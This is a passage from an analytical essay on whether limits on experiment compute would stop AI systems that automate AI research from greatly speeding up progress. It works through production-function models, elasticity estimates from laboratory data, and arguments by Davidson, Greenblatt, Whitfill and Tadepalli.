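In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what would follow if compute were the only input to research. They forecast AI models' time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

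In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves through experiment compute, *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\theta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and θ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$\text{growth of } A \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\theta}}$$

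If experiment compute stayed constant, *A* would keep rising and its growth rate would fall. Steady growth requires the top and bottom of the fraction to grow at the same rate, which gives

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\theta} \times \text{growth of } E$$

Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and improvements in the efficiency of their methods. Efficiency improves more slowly because laboratories can't increase their experiments fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of 2.2 a year, efficiency growth eventually falls to a factor of 1.7, and effective compute grows only 3.9-fold.

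Whitfill and colleagues observe that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In the model, this means the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons.

They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. If the law holds, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The largest models did slightly worse than the line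 predicts, and the team estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections, in which the company's compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay at 80% reliability would be seven years, because higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it would happen after the slowdown. Both delays would be longer if returns to compute diminish, as they seem to for the largest Llama and Qwen models.

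The forecast assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. The Llama and Qwen test can't support that assumption, because it compares models with the same algorithms and shows only how training compute affects them. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

When the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. If AI systems made research labour grow fivefold a year, even after compute growth slowed, the same formula would give a reduction of only about a third. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to a slowdown with human researchers, but it can't be used to predict what automated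 researchers would achieve.

Its assumption of steady growth has also held up poorly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. Nothing suggests that growth in training compute sped up nearly as much, so something else probably contributed.

### Hardware and software improving together

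The history of computing also suggests that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. In several fields, both before and after the rise of deep learning, software and hardware seem to have improved at similar rates. This is what we should expect if ideas come from experiments, because faster hardware allows more of them, but there would be no obvious reason for the rates to match if ideas came mainly from clever people.

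Whether algorithms are improving as fast as hardware depends on how one measures hardware. Image classifiers improved faster than Moore's law between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress is 2.7-fold a year. That is well above the growth in AI chip performance per dollar, which Barnett puts at about 1.3-fold a year, but well below the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary so widely that software could be keeping pace with compute or falling far behind.

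Even a perfect correlation between compute and algorithmic progress would have other possible explanations. When a field looks promising, investors pay for both more chips and more researchers, so compute would rise with progress even if the researchers were responsible for nearly all the progress. Better algorithms also make each chip more useful, which can lead companies to buy more.

Faster hardware can also make existing algorithms look better without any new experiments. Suppose an old program takes *n*² steps to process *n* items and a newer one takes *n* log₂ *n*. The newer program is about 100 times as fast with a thousand items, and about 50,000 times as fast with a million, which a faster computer makes practical. This gain grows with scale, like the transformer's advantage, so comparing the two programs over the years would show software improving along with hardware.

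Tom Davidson of Forethought, whom Josephson cites, points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world has enough compute for fewer runs at the frontier scale. This is some evidence against a tight link between experiment compute and algorithmic progress. If a leading laboratory's compute triples each year while the largest runs grow fivefold, the number of such runs it could do falls by 40% a year. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal advances that depend on scale. Both could be right, because progress may depend on total experiment compute without depending on runs near the frontier. Total experiment compute has risen along with the number of researchers, so the historical record can't separate their effects.

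## Whether research labour can replace compute

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. For cognitive labour *L* and experiment compute *E*, the usual choice is

$$F = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *F* is research effort, and all three quantities are scaled to equal 1 at their present levels. A 10% increase in either input then raises *F* by about 5%. The parameter ρ determines how quickly the gains shrink when a laboratory keeps adding one input without the other.

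Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which describes how a cost-conscious laboratory responds to prices. If researchers' pay rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, the laboratory would use about 7% more compute per researcher with a σ of 0.7, and about 21% more with a σ of 2. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs compute and researchers in a fixed proportion.

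### What a hundredfold increase in labour would achieve

The table shows research effort when labour grows and experiment compute stays at 1. The last column uses the Cobb-Douglas form, *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45, in which σ is exactly 1 and labour has slightly more weight than compute.

| Labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
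| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 45 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The ceilings come from the negative exponent. When ρ is −0.4, the labour term is ½ × *L*^−0.4, which shrinks as labour grows. At 100 times the labour, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.08, so effort is (0.08 + 0.5)^−2.5, or 3.9. With unlimited labour the term disappears, and effort can't exceed 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7. At 100 times the labour, another 10% of compute would raise effort by more than 8%, while another 10% of labour would raise it by little more than 1%.

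Under Cobb-Douglas, every tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 3.5. This gain depends on labour's weight. If the weight were 0.41, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggested, 100 times the labour would give 6.6 times the effort instead of 12.6.

The ceilings are even more sensitive to the weights. If compute's present weight is *s* instead of one half, the ceiling is

$$s^{1/\rho}$$

The different readings of OpenAI's accounts gave compute a weight between 42% and 85%. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling falls from 8.7 at the lowest weight to 1.5 at the highest. At ρ = −0.2, it falls from 76 to 2.3. Forecasters therefore need to know both the current balance of inputs and how easily one replaces the other, and neither number is well established.

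### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a simple model of automated research in which cognitive labour is the only input. It cautions that such a model overstates the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration if experiments also matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

Epoch AI's researchers later gave a numerical version of the argument, in a post that Tom Davidson quotes and disputes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and used as an example Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that a σ this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

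Davidson isn't sure where the figure of "less than tenfold" comes from, but he reconstructs the argument from the ceiling on the speed of progress. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is about 0.7 and the two inputs have equal weight, progress can never exceed 5.7 times its present speed, even with an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers. It would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Other estimates from the wider economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies ceilings from just under 2 to about 100 times the present speed.

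### Davidson's replies

Some of the replies give reasons to distrust any borrowed estimate of σ. Economists find σ hard to measure even in factories, where the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by only about a factor of two in their data. An acceleration on fixed hardware would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. In the production function, doubling labour raises effort by a factor of 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, and by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. No one could reliably detect so small a difference in factory data, but as labour keeps growing, the first formula limits the increase in effort to a factor of 5.7, while the second sets no limit.

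Davidson also points out that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But over decades, economies also build more capital, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't do. And a steady division of income between labour and capital, the main reason for using Cobb-Douglas in the long run, can also occur with a low σ if technology keeps making labour more productive.

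In an extreme case that Davidson credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AIs could replace experiments entirely by reasoning through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. AIs also run on chips, and reasoning through an experiment would take them far more computation than running it.

A stronger reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only for running them. If training algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the production function with ρ = −0.4, 100 times the labour and 10 times the experiments give about 24 times the research effort, compared with 3.9 times if the number of experiments stays fixed. The limit on how much extra labour can add would therefore keep rising as algorithms improved.

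One objection is that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more experiments of that size. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed as frontier-scale runs have become scarcer, and that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. They can do this with a series of small trials of increasing size, but the method works reliably only for ideas whose gains follow a smooth trend.

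He also argues that a laboratory can improve AI in several ways and can choose whichever needs the least compute. It might rely on small experiments, design better experiments, collect better data, or improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A compute shortage stops progress only if it blocks all of these. This seems right for the early stages, because work on scaffolding or faster code needs little training. However, a laboratory that moved all its automated researchers to the work that needs the least compute would use up the easy gains there first.

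Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, supports part of this reply. Most of the cost of a small experiment is the time spent writing code, so cheap labour should help a great deal. But the researchers weren't sure that many small experiments could replace a large one. At Kyutai, automated coding would have sped up the many small runs behind Moshi, but those runs used little of the compute and may have mattered less than the large ones.

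The reply that most influences Davidson's own estimate is that the ceilings are implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he finds it implausible that the maximum is less than 10 times the present speed, which rules out values of ρ below −0.3. He also doubts that it is below 30 times. Laboratories could improve every part of their software, stop unpromising experiments early and run many more small ones. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

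That is a good reason not to use the manufacturing figure, but it only weakly supports any other figure. The maximum speed is itself in dispute, and the researchers were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply say the maximum is low.

He also objects that the factory estimates cover more workers but not better or faster ones, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He thinks values in this range give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But under the formula with equal weights, 1,000 times the labour already gives 10 times the effort if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0.

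His overall estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. So someone can reject the argument from factories and still think a compute bottleneck will probably prevent growth that fast.

### The growth of compute since AlexNet

Greenblatt also objects to the low values of σ, but he argues from the history of AI instead of from forecasts. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by only three or four orders of magnitude. If labour and compute were strong complements, this imbalance should have made one of them nearly useless at the margin.

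Setting ρ to −0.4 in the production function gives implausible results, whether compute and labour are assumed to have equal weight today or in 2012. If they have equal weight today, compute would have had 99% of the weight in 2012, when compute was 100 million times smaller and labour 1,000 times smaller. Doubling the number of researchers that year would have sped up progress by less than 1%. If they had equal weight in 2012, compute would have only 1% of the weight now, and laboratories would be wasting most of the billions they spend on chips.

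Greenblatt adds that complements should take a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. Compute has become much cheaper, but laboratories have not cut its share of their budgets.

Davidson found this argument convincing against the simple version of the production function, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thinks it is weaker if the second input is the number of experiments near frontier scale. The largest training runs have grown along with total compute, so a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than a decade ago, and perhaps slightly fewer. Each one has become more expensive, which would explain why laboratories spend so much on compute.

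He guesses that labour, adjusted for duplicated work and falling average quality, has grown about tenfold relative to the number of near-frontier experiments. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute started with equal weights, compute's weight would have risen from 50% to 72%. That is within the range from OpenAI's accounts, so the history is still compatible with a strong compute bottleneck.

Greenblatt himself suggests another way to defend a ceiling. Extra labour might stop helping once researchers have designed their experiments as well as anyone could, even if extra compute always helps. The standard production function can't represent this because it treats its two inputs symmetrically. He considers a model that does somewhat plausible, but doubts that the ceiling is as low as 10 times the present speed.

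The AlexNet argument therefore shows that raw compute and labour can't be strong complements over such a wide range. Whether it applies to a future in which the number of chips is fixed depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. That size also determines the results of the only direct estimate of σ for AI laboratories.

### Wages and chip prices at four laboratories

Compute became cheaper relative to labour in the years after AlexNet. A laboratory would respond by using more compute per researcher even if the two were complements, so the useful evidence is how strongly laboratories responded. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this response for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

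Like the calculation from OpenAI's spending, their method assumes that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute. For the production function above, with *w* for the cost of labour and *p* for the price of compute, this gives

$$\frac{E}{L} = \left(\frac{w}{p}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Taking logarithms turns σ into the slope of a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

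Unequal weights add a constant but don't change the slope. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour and laboratories respond by using ten times as much of it per researcher, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2. The model also allows for permanent differences between companies, such as one company always using more compute than the others.

When Whitfill and Wu used research compute as the input, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, 100 times the labour would give about 35 times the research effort. But the formula also implies that the laboratories' present staff could do nearly a third of their current research without any chips, so it can't hold over the whole range.

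Their alternative version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

$$\text{experiments} = x \times \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute}}$$

The factor *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs with a thousandth of the frontier compute, *x* is 1,000. In this version, σ was estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

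### One history, two answers

The same data can support both results. Suppose, as a simplified example, that over some years pay stays constant, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and laboratories respond by increasing their research compute per researcher 100-fold. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.

Now suppose that the largest training runs also become 100 times larger. Each near-frontier experiment then takes 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 10 times as much. A laboratory can still afford as many of these experiments per researcher as before, but no more. It has not replaced any of them with labour despite the higher cost, so on this reading σ is 0.

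Which result is right therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control variable should not change the estimate, but it changes the estimate enormously. This favours the version with near-frontier experiments, though not decisively, because a control variable can also make a mistaken model worse. They do not claim to know which version is correct, and say that the version with raw compute has better data.

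The data are poor in both cases. The pay data come partly from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The headcounts include operations and product staff. For chip prices, the team used cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company had in each year. The dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

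Research compute is the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that proportion to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments has been constant, and that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of σ then depends mainly on how the number of staff changed with prices.

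Later evidence suggests that the proportion was wrong and has not stayed constant. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments and other research as for final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio had always been nine, the estimates would not change, because multiplying research compute by a constant does not affect the slope. But the share of compute that Olmo's developers used for development rose sharply between model generations. A similar trend at the four laboratories would bias the estimates.

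Critics of the study raised further problems. Wages leave out the cost of training new staff, which was probably highest at OpenAI and Anthropic because they grew fastest. The companies may also have bought chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research later. Better algorithms made each operation more useful, so compute became cheaper than the rental prices show. If better algorithms made experiments ten times as efficient over the period in the simplified example, the first estimate of σ would fall from 2 to 1.5.

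Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. In one, they used local wages for skilled workers to predict what the companies paid, because better researchers might both earn more and use more compute. Standard errors are in brackets in the table.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
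| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the second column but less so for the first. With different compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements with a ceiling of about 325 if they have equal weight. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. The evidence that labour can easily replace compute therefore depends partly on how one measures chip prices.

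The near-zero estimate has a different limitation as a guide to automated research, because it treats *x* as fixed. This assumes that automated researchers would be no better than people at extrapolating from small runs, yet better extrapolation is one of the main ways labour might replace compute. If AI systems learned to predict results at 10^26 FLOP from trials at 10^21 instead of 10^22, the same chips could test ten times as many ideas, even if σ were 0. Data from 2014 to 2024 can't show whether AI systems will learn to do this.

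Researchers who model automated AI research often don't address whether labour can replace compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, but this measures how easily one research task replaces another, not how easily labour replaces experiments. The paper models only the compute that runs AI researchers, and it explicitly excludes the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute stops the acceleration.

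### Giving research teams different budgets

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think more analysis of existing data will add little, and that experiments are the best way forward. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much algorithmic progress each group makes. Random budgets would separate the effect of compute from that of talent, which company data can't do. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

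A trial that varied only compute would measure how much progress depends on compute at one level of staffing. To estimate σ, the organisers would also have to vary labour, for example by giving both small and large teams small and large compute budgets. Team size would have to vary a great deal. With equal weights, ten times the labour multiplies effort by 2.4 if ρ is −0.4 and by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, and variation between teams could easily hide that difference. With 100 times the labour, the figures are 3.9 and 10. Nobody can hire human teams on that scale for a trial, but AI agents could make such a trial affordable.

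Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. This would measure *x* and help decide between the two versions of the production function. But a test at the frontier needs frontier compute, which only a few companies have. Ho and Whitfill further propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, since data may respond to labour and compute differently from algorithms.

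No published trial seems to have randomly assigned compute budgets to human research teams. The closest work uses AI agents. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, worth roughly $2,400. Agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a certain total budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model.

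Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. This is weak evidence that compute becomes the main constraint once labour is cheap, even though, under the production function, cheaper labour takes a smaller share of spending only if labour and compute are complements. METR gave the agents continuous access to four groups of H100s and thinks they ran experiments inefficiently as a result, so the runs reveal little about how well the agents could manage with fewer chips.

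In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher. Among runs by the same agent and model, the rank correlation between budget use and score was 0.55 over 312 runs. Among runs that used more than three-quarters of the budget, it was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the narrower range may explain part of the drop. The agents chose how much to use, so the causation could run the other way, with agents continuing when their search was going well.

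In the same study, 95 runs used less than a quarter of the budget. All of them still completed the 40 experiments that counted under the rules, but with methods that needed less compute. The agents could therefore maintain the number of experiments with much less compute, as Davidson's argument requires. Low-budget runs also tended to score lower, so their experiments may have been less informative.

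Researchers now have the tools to test properly whether labour can replace compute. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent pays for generating data, training models and evaluating them from a fixed budget, and must stop when the money runs out. An experimenter can change the budget and leave everything else the same. Varying the number of agents as well would give a direct estimate of σ, but only for agents of that quality and for models small enough to train many times.

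## What changes when AI substitutes for the best researchers

The usual production function treats labour as a single quantity, so enough average researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The usual assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. The students would do even worse with a fixed stock of chips, because most of them would have nothing to run their experiments on.

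### Four ways to replace a researcher

"Automating researchers" can mean adding workers of average skill, making many copies of an AI as good as the best researchers, making the same minds think faster, or building an AI with more skill than any human. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect that progress in AI research could make AI systems faster, more capable and more numerous at the same time (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026), but these changes have different effects when compute for experiments is fixed.

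Workers of average skill can write code, fix bugs and keep the chips running. Once every chip is in use, any further experiments they propose have to wait.

Copies of the best researchers would bring excellent judgement to every experiment, including the many small ones that a laboratory's leading researchers have no time for. The gain may be smaller than it sounds, because those researchers probably already choose the largest runs, and at Kyutai a few large runs used most of the compute.

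Faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose a researcher spends three days planning each run and four days waiting for it to finish. If she could think 50 times as fast, the cycle would shrink from seven days to just over four. But if other teams were already using the chips during her three days of planning, the laboratory would run no more experiments. The main benefit would be that each experiment could draw on more earlier results.

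If an AI were more skilled at research than any human, it could learn more from each experiment, so a shortage of chips would not cancel its advantage. That advantage would be limited by how much anyone can work out about an experiment before running it.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). It describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

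The following numbers are invented. A laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a year, and 2% of the experiments produce a usable advance. The table shows what happens when the laboratory changes its labour or its chips.

| Change | Experiments | Success rate | Usable advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Ten times as many average researchers | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| The best researcher's judgement on every experiment | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
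| The same judgement, with a thousand more copies | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Judgement far better than any human's | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Three times the chips, with the original staff | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

Better judgement triples the laboratory's output with no new chips. Running more copies of the AI then adds little, because a few copies can already choose all 1,000 experiments.

Using the extra copies to produce more proposals would not help the laboratory find more that work. Suppose 2% of all proposals would work, and the best researcher is 3.13 times as likely to approve a good one as a bad one. Then 6% of the approved proposals would work. With ten times as many proposals, the researcher would approve ten times as many, but 6% of them would still work and the laboratory could still test only 1,000.

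A second opinion on a proposal helps if it is independent. If two equally skilled judges made unrelated mistakes, 17% of the proposals they both approved would work. With three judges, 38% would. Copies of a single AI would probably share many of their mistakes, so a laboratory might gain more from a few dissimilar AI systems than from a million copies of one.

Even with perfect judgement, a laboratory in this example could make no more than 1,000 advances a year, and real laboratories would fall well short of that because they can't foresee every result. The success rate also doesn't measure the size of the advances. A laboratory could raise its success rate by testing only safe ideas, and make less progress as a result.

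### Duplicated effort

Researchers who work in parallel often repeat one another's work. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ, on research effort:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto (\text{research effort})^{\lambda}$$

If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. For example, suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. On average, they will test about 63 different ideas. A group of 1,000 researchers would test nearly all 100, so ten times the labour covers only 1.6 times as many ideas.

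A manager could prevent this by assigning the ideas, and AI systems may coordinate better than people do. But some waste is harder to avoid, because one team's result can make another team's experiment pointless while it is still running. A single researcher who works 100 times as fast sees each result before choosing the next experiment. Increasing researchers' speed is therefore worth more than increasing their number by the same factor, if the chips can run experiments fast enough.

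### The tasks that people still do

Automated researchers may also be unable to do some of the work. Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another and lets AI perform a share α of them. People do the rest, so they become the bottleneck if AI labour is plentiful. With *L* human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

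Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity between research tasks, at 0.61. The table shows research effort relative to what the human staff could achieve alone. In the middle column, the laboratory's AI labour is equivalent to 99 times its human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 99 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

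If AI can do only half the tasks, AI labour equal to 99 times the human staff achieves nearly as much as unlimited AI labour would, but if AI can do 99% of them, the amount of AI labour is the limit. A laboratory that automated all its coding but left the choice of experiments to people could therefore still be limited by its people.

Tadepalli calls the share of tasks AI can do "capability", and the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute "efficiency". Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware requires both to improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do hold back progress. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

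For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to at least double both efficiency and the ceiling set by the human tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are that efficiency rises 2.1-fold and the ceiling about 11-fold. Efficiency only just meets the condition, and it rose less than the ceiling in 80% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development.

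The efficiency estimate divides two growth rates. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year on a natural logarithmic scale (2.5-fold), and research labour by about 0.86 (2.4-fold):

$$\frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

The result is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The 0.92 combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest estimate covers only improvements that help equally at any scale, and would give a ratio of about 0.1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs in the model.

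Capability can't be observed directly, so Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, ordering research tasks by how long they take a person and assuming that an AI can do all those shorter than its time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But a task's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, since choosing a research direction can take an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than a month of coding.

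The model also represents skill above the human level only as greater efficiency, so an AI that chooses experiments three times as well is equivalent to three AIs with the original skill. In the invented laboratory, however, better choices triple output, while extra copies add almost nothing. The model can equate the two because it leaves out experiment compute, and Tadepalli acknowledges that it therefore excludes an acceleration driven by superhuman taste.

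### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question by imagining a company with worse researchers. It compares three companies with the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100s running for a year.

| Company | Staff | Quality of staff | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Nobody above today's median | 1 week |
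| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Similar to today's leading companies | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has so little time and talent that Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, expects NormalCorp to match its total progress in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that if losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, a similar gain should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

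The staff numbers allow for duplicated effort. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has only a fifth as many. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two changes as about equally important by using an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller workforce and 0.3 for the larger one:

$$5^{0.7} \approx 3.1, \qquad 50^{0.3} \approx 3.2$$

Having 50 times the staff therefore contributes only about a factor of three. The rest of the gain comes from speed and quality.

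The thought experiment also assumes that the AI researchers use only a fifth of the company's compute, and that each needs only about ten H100s to think at 50 times human speed. It assumes that algorithms have improved enough for 100 H100s to train a model about as useful as GPT-4 in a week, which makes small experiments far more informative than they are today. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas.

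The argument depends most on the assumption that gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts. That assumption is false if labour and compute are strong complements. In the production function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research 26 times slower, while multiplying it by 100 makes research only 3.9 times faster. It is therefore consistent to expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only moderately well.

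Greenblatt and Lifland compare this possibility to growing wheat. A farm with far less water would produce much less, but a farm that already had enough would gain little from more. They doubt that AI laboratories are like the second farm, and cite the growth of compute since AlexNet, which Greenblatt also cites against low values of σ.

They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are no better than our median. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that researchers like ours would add little, and they would be wrong. So unless there is a specific reason to think human researchers already get nearly everything they can from their chips, we should not expect the gains to stop at our level. The thought experiment is a reasonable way to challenge intuitions, but it can't supply the missing evidence about how labour and compute combine.

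Another objection, from a reader's comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), is that imagining a sudden loss of labour exaggerates how much labour matters, though the reader couldn't say by how much. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher and no established way to use them, because laboratories have spent many years adapting their methods to the present balance of people and chips. A company that had always had SlowCorp's resources would have automated more of its tuning and designed its training runs to finish in a day, so it would do better than a modern laboratory that suddenly lost most of its labour.

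One view is that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have produced reasoning models or tool use, because models that small aren't capable enough to show whether the methods work.

In reply, Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller final run, of about 10^25 FLOP, and do many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would give up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal rate, automated researchers would make four years of progress in about ten weeks. Runs of that size are also far larger than GPT-2's, so fewer ideas should fail only because the models are too weak. The proposal would reduce the problem of experiments that need a lot of compute, but a laboratory would eventually want to use its full compute,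 and some of the new methods might not scale.

### How the AI Futures Project models taste

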